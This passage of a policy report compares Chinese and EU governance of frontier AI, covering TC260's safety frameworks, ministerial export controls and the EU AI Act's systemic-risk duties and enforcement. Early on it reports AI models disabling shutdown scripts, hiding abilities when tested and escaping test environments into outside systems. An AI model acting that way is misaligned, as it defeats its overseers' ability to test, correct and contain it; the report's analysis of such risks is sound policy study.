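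By September 2026, TC260 could cite real events. The third version of its framework describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. The last example closely matches the Hugging Face intrusion, though the text names no company. The committee also says that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and asks whether its speed and direction could exceed human prediction and control.

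Much of the third version concerns AI agents. OhmyNews reports that, under a new appendix, organisations should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, have a person approve risky actions, and cancel the agent's credentials when they retire it. These precautions would help against a careless or hijacked agent, but less against one able to steal another agent's credentials.

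Chinese models have caused some of the same problems. Outlook India mentions researchers' claim that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped a closed test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

Security officials describe the danger differently. On 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released the third version, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article listing six risks from AI. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, a Hong Kong summary, lists them as threats to political security, more powerful cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign monopolies, strain on social governance, and changes in warfare. Chen cited Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that cyberattacks had entered a new stage. Loss of human control over a model is not one of his six headings. Within the Chinese party-state, as in Washington, the threat an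 official chooses to emphasize seems to depend partly on the official's job.

### Binding duties and statements of principle

The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. One new article commits the state to supporting AI research, data and computing power, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. Another applies Xi's security concept, and the pairing of development and security, to all cybersecurity work. The amendments also raised fines for network operators, to as much as 10 million yuan in the worst cases. But the AI article places no duties on developers. It gives officials a legal basis for later rules but does not specify their content.

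| Text | Main threat named | Body responsible | Legal power | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Illegal or destabilising content | Internet regulator and six other bodies | Administrative rules under existing laws | Binding on services offered to the public |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023, and Action Plan, 2025 | Misuse, loss of control, foreign barriers to technology | Government leaders and diplomats | None | Principles and proposals for other countries |
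| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024–2026 | Content, supply cut-offs and extreme risks | Standards committee | None | Guidance, which later standards may make firmer |
| National emergency plan, 2025 | AI incidents, among many other emergencies | State Council, China's cabinet | Administrative plan | Preparation by officials |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, 2026 | Attacks on networks, unspecified AI risks | Legislature, with enforcement by several agencies | Statute | Binding on network operators, but none specific to AI developers |
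| 15th Five-Year Plan, 2026 | Dependence on foreign technology, dangers in new fields | Party leadership and legislature | State plan | Tasks for officials |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Agents that get out of control | Internet regulator, economic planner and industry ministry | Policy document | Safeguards for developers, with a mandatory standard in preparation |

These texts are all public, so they lack secrecy, one of the five markers of a security measure. Officials could still apply them in secret.

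China's duties on AI developers are firmest for information and social order. The government pursues self-reliance through funding and official plans, which require few duties on developers. Officials have written a great deal about extreme risks from the models but made little of it compulsory. The agent policy is the main exception. According to Outlook India, it lists "operational loss of control" as a risk, expects developers to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and says users should keep the final decision. Neither the policy nor the standard in preparation sets limits on training a dangerous model.

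### Policy or diplomacy

Specialists disagree about whether China's language on extreme risk is a guide to future policy or is meant mainly to impress foreigners.

There is a case for reading these texts as diplomacy. The first framework's stated purpose was to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus among governments and international organisations. TC260 supplied official English translations. A Chinese expert quoted in China Daily presented the second version as aligning with international norms and offering a "China solution" to global governance. The 2025 Action Plan, which the government announced at an international conference in Shanghai, similarly proposes risk assessments and sharing information on threats, but is not binding.

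China's standards also lagged behind its rhetoric. Early in 2025, the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that national plans for AI standards explicitly mentioned frontier risks. When the first national standards on AI security were finalized, a later issue found that they still dealt with current harms. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition in Chinese writing of the central term, AI "loss of control". Without one, a regulator would struggle to enforce a ban on it.

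China Media Project objects on different grounds. Ten of the seventeen Chinese companies that signed an "AI safety" pledge in December 2024 also helped write the content standards, so "safety" probably meant something different to them than to the Western researchers who saw the pledge as a sign of agreement on catastrophic risk. The warning about translation is reasonable, but a company can test for both political content and help with weapons.

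Sheehan and Singer think the framework is aimed mainly at a domestic audience. TC260 released the second version at China's annual cybersecurity week rather than waiting for the United Nations General Assembly the following week, where it would have had a much larger foreign audience. The follow-up work also suggests that the framework is not only for show. The earlier version had already led to a plan for technical standards within four months, and then to finished standards on labelling AI content. Ten days after the second version appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks.

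Xi's statements also support the domestic reading. In April 2025 he told the Politburo to build systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, so that AI stays "safe, reliable and controllable". TC260's 2026 text lists the same three systems. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Xi addressed human control again in July 2026, and that officials are working on broader AI legislation. Officials have strong reasons to repeat Xi's phrases whether or not they share his concern, so the repetition is better evidence that they are following instructions than that they agree with him.

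Some of the debate is plainly meant for Chinese readers. Weng (翁, 2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, a Chinese-language article from the Central Party School, uses an AI "Chernobyl" as a metaphor and argues for safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. The article shows that the subject is open to discussion at the school that trains senior officials, though one doctoral student's work does not show what leaders think.

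The same officials can want both safer agents and a better reputation abroad. Since Sheehan and Singer wrote, the government has issued a policy on agents and begun a mandatory standard, which strengthens the domestic reading for agents. Support for that reading has grown much less on weapons and self-improving models, where the texts still offer mostly principles. Officials also admit they lack the means to check companies' work. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio, an official from the internet regulator's technical centre says there is an urgent need for regular professional tests for contaminated training data and hidden backdoors, and of models' safeguards.

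The finished agent standard will show better than another edition of the framework whether the language on loss of control has become policy. If the standard requires developers to test whether an agent can escape its environment, and forbids the release of agents that do, then it has. If it mostly requires agents to refuse forbidden topics, that would support the sceptics.

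## China: the bodies that decide

China's texts on AI come from a standards committee, several ministries, the legislature and the Communist Party's leaders. These bodies have different powers and different reasons to care about frontier models. Two episodes give some idea of how they work together. A group of scientists spent years trying to interest the leadership in catastrophic risk, and ministries restricted Chinese AI companies during 2026.

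### Who can order what

The Communist Party stands above the state. Its Politburo, and especially the seven-member Standing Committee under Xi Jinping, sets the general line that ministries must follow. Party commissions coordinate work that involves several ministries, and Xi heads the ones for national security and cyberspace. The State Council, China's cabinet, runs the ministries and issues regulations.

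Party and state bodies also overlap. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, is also the office of the Party's cyberspace commission. Since 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology has also served as the office of a Party commission on science, so a company in a dispute with either body is also in a dispute with the Party.

The last column of the table is an inference from each body's duties and record, since few of them explain their motives.

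| Body | What it can order | What it tends to want |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo and Party commissions | Priorities for every other body, and a final decision when ministries disagree | Growth, self-reliance and secure Party rule |
| State Council | Regulations, national plans and emergency measures | Wide use of AI without social disruption |
| Cyberspace Administration | Filing, assessment, correction or suspension of public AI services | Control over what models say |
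| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planner | Industrial plans, and the reversal of foreign investments after a security review | Investment at home and Chinese ownership of important technology |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical rules | Strong domestic companies |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research programmes and ethics rules, and a joint say over technology exports | Scientific breakthroughs |
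| Ministry of Commerce | Export licences and bans | Foreign sales without the loss of key technology |
| Ministry of State Security | Investigations of espionage and leaks | Secrecy and protection from foreign intelligence services |
| Standards committee TC260 | Little by itself, though regulators rely on its standards | Tests that companies can carry out |
| Provincial and city governments | Subsidies, local rules and the first review of many applications | Successful local companies |

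Companies and outside experts cannot issue binding rules, but they can give their views to the officials who do. Companies help write TC260's standards. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi soon after the company released its R1 model in January 2025. Academics often bring policy ideas to senior leaders, and university presidents are generally Party officials.

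Beijing has so many other means of control that it has little need to take over an AI company. The Cairo Review calls its approach "state steering", in which officials direct companies through data rules, government purchasing, access to computing power and partnerships with state-owned firms. It says Beijing can compel a laboratory to cooperate more easily than Washington can, but that a laboratory may fall behind if it loses its best researchers or waits for permission at each step. On this account, Beijing would formally nationalise a company only if its other tools had failed, for example if an indispensable company resisted guidance on military or security work.

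### How an idea travelled upward

Some Chinese scientists were worried about catastrophic risks from AI by the late 2010s. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces how that concern led to an organisation with official backing, based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports.

The idea entered policy in 2021, when an advisory committee to the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms. One of them was that AI must always remain under human control. The committee's chair was Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing who also advises the State Council. Regulators were more concerned with controlling online content at the time, and the norms had little immediate effect.

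In November 2023 China took part in a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, where Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes, giving the scientists a model to copy. The following June, Chinese speakers at a conference in Beijing publicly favoured a Chinese equivalent. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for "an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Its official explanation mentioned employment, privacy and international norms, so the committee may not have had catastrophic risk in mind, but supporters of an institute could still cite the decision.

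Several groups then competed for the role. New institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a national institute. The outcome, announced in Paris in February 2025, was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions. Forming a network spared the government from choosing one of the competing groups. The members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. One of these two bodies, the China Center for Information Industry Development, had done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide administrative support or to speak for industrial development.

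The people behind the association matter more than its structure. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has received a public letter of praise from Xi. In 2024 he told a conference in Shanghai that humans had found a way to create a "new species" far more powerful than themselves. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, introduced the association to foreign readers in an English-language article. She defended China's practice of releasing models openly, arguing that openness makes faults easier to find, though she conceded that it may also make models easier to misuse. She both called for cooperation on catastrophic risk and defended Chinese industry, which may help explain why officials were comfortable with the association.

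CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad. In June 2025 it had no visible staff or budget of its own and no mandate to test Chinese models. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year, soon had more than 100 staff, and tests models itself. CnAISDA's listed address was at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Some members did test models, including on whether they would help with dangerous chemicals, but as separate institutions, and the quality of the tests was sometimes unclear.

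None of the 2026 Chinese measures described here gives the association a testing role. In September 2026 an official called for regular tests of models' safeguards, which also suggests that no national body was running them.

The idea may still have reached China's top leaders. The official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI, two months after the association's launch in Paris, warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Singer and colleagues think the association's supporters may have influenced the summary's language, including the call for risk warning and emergency response. Those supporters had also asked for early-warning thresholds in the document they distributed in Paris. But Chinese governments use the same vocabulary for floods and epidemics, so the leaders could have chosen it without the scientists' influence.

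### How restrictions travelled downward

The scientists needed years to get an organisation without powers. Ministries moved much faster when the concern was losing technology to foreigners.

In December 2025 the American company Meta signed a $2 billion deal to buy Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. The Commerce Ministry examined the deal, and then the NDRC led a security review. In April 2026 the NDRC ordered Meta to unwind the purchase. This is the firmest evidence of how far Beijing will go, because an official body made the decision and the deal was reversed as a result. In early June the authorities issued broader rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology and data.

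What happened next is less certain. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, a Reuters report from July 2026, relies on three unnamed people. They said that over the previous month the Commerce Ministry had met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, with NDRC officials also present, and discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Two of the sources said the talks covered both closed models and more open ones. One said officials had discussed making leaks or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law, and limiting who could fund start-ups. The ministries and companies did not respond to Reuters.

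The evidence on Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, is weaker still. According to an opinion column in Business Standard, officials ordered the company to get government approval before accepting foreign venture capital. The column does not identify the agency, the legal basis or the date, so the claim needs better confirmation.

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology made part of the policy public in Announcement 48. It proposed adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The announcement also required companies to register exports of any listed technology in advance, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for this requirement in earlier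 revisions of the catalogue, and suggests that officials want better information before they decide what to license.

| Measure | Evidence | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal of the Manus purchase | Official order | Carried out |
| Rules on overseas deals | Official rules | Issued in June 2026 |
| Limits on foreign access to top models | Unnamed sources | Under discussion in July; the October draft is narrower |
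| Approval of foreign capital for Moonshot | Newspaper column | Unconfirmed |
| Registration before export | Official announcement | In force since 16 October 2026 |
| New export bans and licences | Official draft | Comments closed on 15 November; no final version known |

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, describes the catalogue as a proposal. However, the law firm appears to have written it while the consultation was open, so it is weak evidence that nothing had changed by December.

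### What the October draft would control

The draft would ban the export of six of the 23 AI technologies and require licences for the other 17. The bans cover AI that writes and disguises malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also cover models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law.

For large models in general, the draft would require a licence to export the weights, source code and other core technology of any model that meets one of three tests:

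- Its developer used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it, the same threshold as in President Biden's 2023 order.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that include its weights.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on any of several measures, such as performance, usage or safety.

No model would have met the first test when the ministries published the draft. According to ChinaTalk, which cites Epoch AI, the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, met the second test. A parameter count suits Chinese conditions better than a computing threshold because companies short of chips often build very large models that use only a small part of their network for each task. Such models need less computing power to train than their size suggests. A developer could still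 evade the second test by keeping a model just under two trillion parameters. The third test is vague because the draft names no ranking body and rankings often disagree.

The proposed restrictions on AI exports have generous exemptions. *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (IT之家, 2026) reprints the Commerce Ministry's answers to reporters. Technology that is already public would fall outside the catalogue. Releasing a restricted model openly would need a licence, but the ministry would grant it automatically. Foreign customers could keep using restricted models over the internet, because the technology would stay in China. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, though a Chinese company could get an automatic licence if it used its own overseas cloud.

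The draft is therefore nearly the reverse of the American order of June 2026, which stopped foreigners from using two models even though the weights stayed with the company. The draft would mainly keep foreigners from owning or copying the technology, but let them pay to use it. It also does not go as far as a proposal that Chinese legal experts discussed in May, according to an official court journal. They proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a ban on public release or foreign use for the most sensitive models.

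The Commerce Ministry justified the controls by citing hazards. It warned that "non-state actors" could use malicious-code tools against national security and humanity as a whole, and said AI must remain under human control. But the catalogue restricts only exports, and criminals inside China are as dangerous as those abroad, although other Chinese laws already punish computer attacks. Judged by whom they restrain, the export ban on malicious-code tools reflects both hazard and rivalry, while the licences for chip designs and training methods mostly reflect rivalry.

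The choice of law also points towards trade regulation. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the catalogue is not part of China's controls on dual-use goods. In the same week, a department of the Central Military Commission, the armed forces' highest body, co-issued new drone-related controls but did not sign the AI announcement.

Companies changed their models before the list became final. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with weaker offensive cyber skills. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its latest flagship model, even though open releases would receive automatic licences. The companies may have been anticipating orders, but they had other reasons for caution. In October the American security firm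 CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Z.ai had carried out security reviews before an open release in August, two months before the draft appeared. But ChinaTalk points out that companies also have an incentive to release large models before the rules take effect, because technology that is already public is exempt.

### Direction, bargaining or reaction

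Three explanations could account for how China came to frame frontier AI this way. The simplest is that Xi and the Politburo decide and everyone else carries out their decisions. There is good evidence that they set the aims. In 2020 Xi told a Politburo study session that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security", and the October controls apply that idea to AI. Ministries have also repeated phrases the Politburo used in April 2025. But these aims are too broad to settle the details. An official told to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" could use that instruction to justify either banning open releases or licensing them automatically.

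Bargaining between agencies would help explain those details. The final 2023 rules on generative AI, issued by seven bodies, were less restrictive than the draft and gave equal weight to development and security. The October catalogue covers deepfake detectors, chip designs and technology for China's minority languages, so several agencies seem to have contributed to it. The ministries say they consulted the agencies in charge of each industry, research institutes and major companies in advance, and the exemptions protect sales that those companies would have wanted to keep. Yet no named official has described a dispute, and the leadership's wish for growth after the pandemic lockdowns could explain the softer rules of 2023. Delegated drafting could have produced the same texts without hard bargaining.

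Reaction to the United States explains the timing better than the content. Two sources in the July report said that Chinese officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China, and the reported meetings took place around the time of the American cut-off in June. An earlier precedent dates from 2020, when Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026).

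However, the Commerce Ministry began examining the Manus purchase before Anthropic announced Mythos. The October draft came three weeks after Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI, when a purely retaliatory government might have waited. The draft also covers solar technology, where China leads and has its own reasons to protect its methods. The ministry called the revision routine and said it targeted no country. Governments often say this about trade controls, but China has revised the catalogue repeatedly since 2001.

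Leaders' aims and American actions probably explain why ministries wanted controls in 2026, while consultation with agencies and companies better explains why the controls have so many exceptions. This fits neoclassical realism fairly well, though it doesn't fit the prediction that Chinese policy would change little under the same leader. In early 2025 Fu Ying was promoting open models abroad, but by mid-2026 officials were reportedly discussing whether to restrict them.

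### A single-minded state?

The Manus case only partly supports the view, often held by outsiders, that the Chinese government is one actor with one plan. Few governments could undo the foreign purchase of a company that had already left the country, but a government in full control would have stopped Manus from moving to Singapore, or Meta from signing. Instead, officials intervened after the deal was public, and sources in the July report said investigators were still looking into other start-ups that had moved abroad. The rival safety institutes in Beijing and Shanghai also suggest that local bodies and experts try their own plans until someone senior chooses among them.

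The military's role is harder to judge. The Cairo Review found no evidence that China's AI laboratories are deeply involved in its military industry, whereas the RUDN University study described close cooperation between the army and companies. The two claims may concern different companies, since makers of drones or surveillance software are not frontier laboratories. Secrecy would also hide evidence that could settle the question.

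Observers of the Chinese government rely mostly on finished texts, short summaries of Politburo sessions and a few unnamed sources. They have less of the material that observers of the American government can use to check anonymous accounts, such as court filings, leaked drafts and officials' public quarrels. Companies that dislike a measure seldom say so, and the Party commissions publish little of what they decide. The Commerce Ministry said it had introduced the October registration requirement "with approval" (经批准), but did not say who had approved it.

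## European Union: product law, with national security left to member states

The European Commission, the EU's executive, lacks the tools that the United States and China used on frontier AI in 2026. It has no intelligence agency to test a model's hacking skills in secret, and national governments issue Europe's export licences. But it has a large body of market law, which since August 2026 has allowed it to make a company withdraw a frontier model from sale in all 27 member states.

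### What the treaties allow

The EU can act only where its members have given it power by treaty. Most of its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that goods and services can cross borders freely. The exceptions are a few provisions on police use of AI, such as facial recognition, which rest on Article 16, which concerns personal data.

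According to the Act's preamble, AI qualifies because some member states were already considering their own rules, and differing rules would have divided the market. Smuha's *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council* gives the fear of a divided market as one of two motives for the law, along with harm to health, safety and fundamental rights that existing law did not cover well.

Article 114 lets the EU regulate only to improve the internal market. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a directive banning most tobacco advertising, because much of the ban did nothing to help trade or fair competition. A law whose stated aim was to defend member states against hostile AI would be open to the same challenge. But Article 114 also tells the Commission to aim for a high level of protection when its proposals concern health, safety or consumers. Lawmakers can therefore address a grave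 danger, provided that the same measure also keeps the internal market from fragmenting. A Commission official who thought frontier AI threatened Europe's survival would still have to propose a law about the internal market.

### The national security exclusion

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each member state, so Article 2(3) of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a company does the work. Negotiators settled this wording in the last stage of talks between the EU institutions, according to Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a post on the legal site Verfassungsblog.

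The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. Suppose a French company sells an AI system to banks and an adapted version to the army. The Act covers the banks' version but not the army's. If the army later lends its version to the police for ordinary criminal cases, the Act applies to that use. A single product sold for both civilian and military use has to comply, although the Act does not restrict how the army uses it. The exclusion mentions AI systems but not the models underneath them, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers a model built only for an army.

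National governments have less freedom on national security than the treaty suggests. Vogiatzoglou points to Court of Justice rulings that separate what a state does itself from what it makes companies do. An intelligence agency that builds its own surveillance tool is outside EU law, but a government that imposes duties on private firms in a field that EU law touches has to respect EU law, even if its purpose is national security. A member state that ordered an AI company to hand over its model's weights might therefore have to defend the order before EU judges.

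The line between national security and public security is also unclear. Public security includes protection against serious crime, and the EU has some powers over it. A terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus would threaten both. The EU can legislate against that danger if it calls it a matter of public security, as it does in the AI Act.

### How grave dangers enter the law

The Act's most demanding rules for models concern "systemic risk". A risk is systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, can spread widely through the products built on them, and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the number of users a model reaches or from the harm it could do to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition is therefore tied to the market, as Article 114 requires,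 but is broad enough to cover almost any catastrophe.

The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) to train it. That is a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, California's statute and China's draft export controls. The difference matters most for Chinese developers, whose largest known training runs used twice the EU threshold but less than China's.

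Computing power creates only a presumption. A developer may argue that its model is harmless despite its size. The Commission may also designate a smaller model that is as capable as the leading ones, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. This only partly fixes the weakness in Biden's method, which would have missed an efficient but dangerous model, because someone still has to notice the model first.

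Article 55 gives the providers of these models four duties:

- They must evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including adversarial (red-team) testing.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks that could affect the EU.
- They must track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- They must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

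These duties are too general to follow without guidance, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. According to CSET, its safety and security chapter requires every provider to assess four specified risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that providers must look for other risks, including major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes.

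Biden's order included all of the four named risks except harmful manipulation, the use of a model to distort what large numbers of people believe or do. China's rules also treat influence over public opinion as a security matter, but they protect Party rule, while the European text protects citizens' freedom to make up their own minds. Trump's June 2026 order has "Security" in its title but covers only cyber capabilities, so it names fewer catastrophic risks than the EU's internal market regulation.

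The Code is voluntary. A company can sign it to show that it meets the Act's requirements, and a company that doesn't sign has to show this by other means. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to the news site Arab48. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Releasing a model openly does not exempt its developer from the systemic-risk duties.

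### One model from notification to fine

Suppose an American company plans to train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and sell it in Europe. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so the deadline may fall before training ends. The Commission then adds the model to a public list, unless the company persuades it that the model poses no systemic risk.

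Under the Code, the company prepares two documents, which AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* compares with papers that leading developers already publish. The Framework sets out how much risk the company will accept and how it will measure that risk. The Model Report shows how the company applied the Framework to this model. To write the report, the company must list the possible dangers, test how likely and severe each is, and compare the results with the limits it chose. If a result exceeds a limit, the company adds safeguards and tests again. Its methods must normally be at least state of the art. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) allows simpler methods only if they can conclusively rule out systemic risk.

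The company can release the model once it judges the risks acceptable, without a licence or prior testing by officials. It also sets its own risk limits, which is the scheme's largest concession to industry. The AI Office can object if the limits are too lax, but it would have to make its case separately for each model.

Suppose that, six months after release, an agent built on the model gets into an electricity network's control system and causes serious, irreversible disruption. The Act requires the company to report this only "without undue delay". The Code sets a deadline of two days for an incident of this kind and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's general purpose AI code of practice*.

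The AI Office can then demand documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself, through ordinary remote access or by examining the source code, and it can hire independent experts to help. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require safeguards, restrict sales, or withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the fine in court.

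On most markers of framing, the EU's approach matches the product-law version of the hypothetical hacking test at the start of this report. It has a civilian office, a published statute, duties for everyone above a threshold, and a right of appeal. It also covers some threats that other governments assign to intelligence agencies.

The scheme is weakest before release. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face began in one such internal test. Yet providers must notify the Commission of some models before they finish training them, and the Code describes evaluation as continuing throughout a model's life. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, also says the rules cover a model's life cycle, Arab48 reports. A company that signed the Code would find it awkward to argue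 that its duties start only at release, but one that did not sign could do so, and a court might have to settle the question.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the powers to inspect models, restrict access and impose fines, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models on the market before August 2025 have a longer transition, so a company may owe different duties for an old model and a new one.

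The Commission began by requesting information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Mätzler may be closer to the facts because Mätzler's firm represents model providers.

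In some of the requests, the AI Office asked about safety and security: how companies protect their models against outsiders, their own staff and the AI itself, whether independent evaluators test the models, and how companies monitor them after release. The others concerned copyright and training data. Virkkunen said about 10 companies received safety requests and about 20 received copyright requests, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, while Mondaq reports more than 30 for copyright alone. Few companies build models advanced enough to raise systemic risk, so the larger copyright figure does not mean the AI Office cares more about copyright than safety.

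The Commission's language hardened as more incidents involving AI agents came to light. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article that quotes the remarks from the news agency AFP.

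In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies questioned. She said the risks were mainly in cybersecurity for now, but that advanced models might later fall into the hands of terrorists or help people develop biological weapons. She added that some warnings from AI companies might be marketing, but that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). Her examples fit the hazard framing, but keeping a dangerous system off the market is ordinary product regulation.

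The requests do not establish that any company broke the law, and nothing published by early December suggests that the Commission had fined a provider or restricted a model. Mätzler reports that the Commission had opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser on testing.

It is doubtful whether the Commission can check the answers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff days before the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, which cannot issue fines, had more than 100 soon after it was founded. A panel of 60 outside experts helps by advising the AI Office, but Virkkunen herself says that advanced models are becoming harder to assess and that good evaluations need a great deal of expertise and time.

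### What the Omnibus changed

The EU amended the AI Act a few days before enforcement began, presenting the changes as a simplification. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) relies on Article 114, like the original act. According to its preamble, technical standards and national supervisors were not ready in time, which made the law more burdensome than lawmakers had expected.

The best-known change delays the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These rules will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 if the AI is part of a regulated product such as a lift or a medical device. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. It weakened the requirement that companies make sure their staff understand AI, so companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

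The more important change for frontier AI is that the Commission's AI Office now has sole authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own model or on one from the same corporate group, and over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Commission already had sole authority over general-purpose models, but an agent and the model inside it could previously have had different supervisors if sister companies made them. National authorities can ask the AI Office to act, and it has four months to say whether it will.

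The Omnibus says the Commission should give the AI Office enough money and permanent expert staff, but it guarantees neither because both are subject to the normal budget process.

It also bans AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A company marketing a "nudification" app can therefore face a higher percentage fine than one that fails to safeguard a model that could help make a biological weapon. A law designed around national security would hardly rank the two offences this way. The AI Act reserves its highest fines for practices it bans outright, and it allows advanced models under certain conditions.

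### More security in regulation

Security entered EU technology policy before the incidents of 2026. Mügge's *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* (2023) starts from the political scientists Andreas Kruck and Moritz Weiss's argument that states increasingly provide security by regulating private companies instead of using their own soldiers and officials, and that this moves power away from the state. One example is a government requiring banks and power companies to defend their own networks.

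Mügge argues that security concerns also shape regulation. Once officials treat digital technology as a security matter, they bring this traditional concern of states into fields where commerce used to come first. In his phrase, there is "more security in regulation" as well as more regulation in security. His example is the EU's AI rules, which were still in draft when he wrote. He considered it undecided whether AI's military importance should dominate all regulation of it, and whether an alliance with the United States should take priority over Europe's own approach.

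*Injecting security into European tech policy*, from the American think tank CEPA, represents one side of that argument. It urged Europe and the United States to build on their shared opposition to Russian aggression and Chinese authoritarianism, to put innovation and competitiveness first in technology policy, and to act together.

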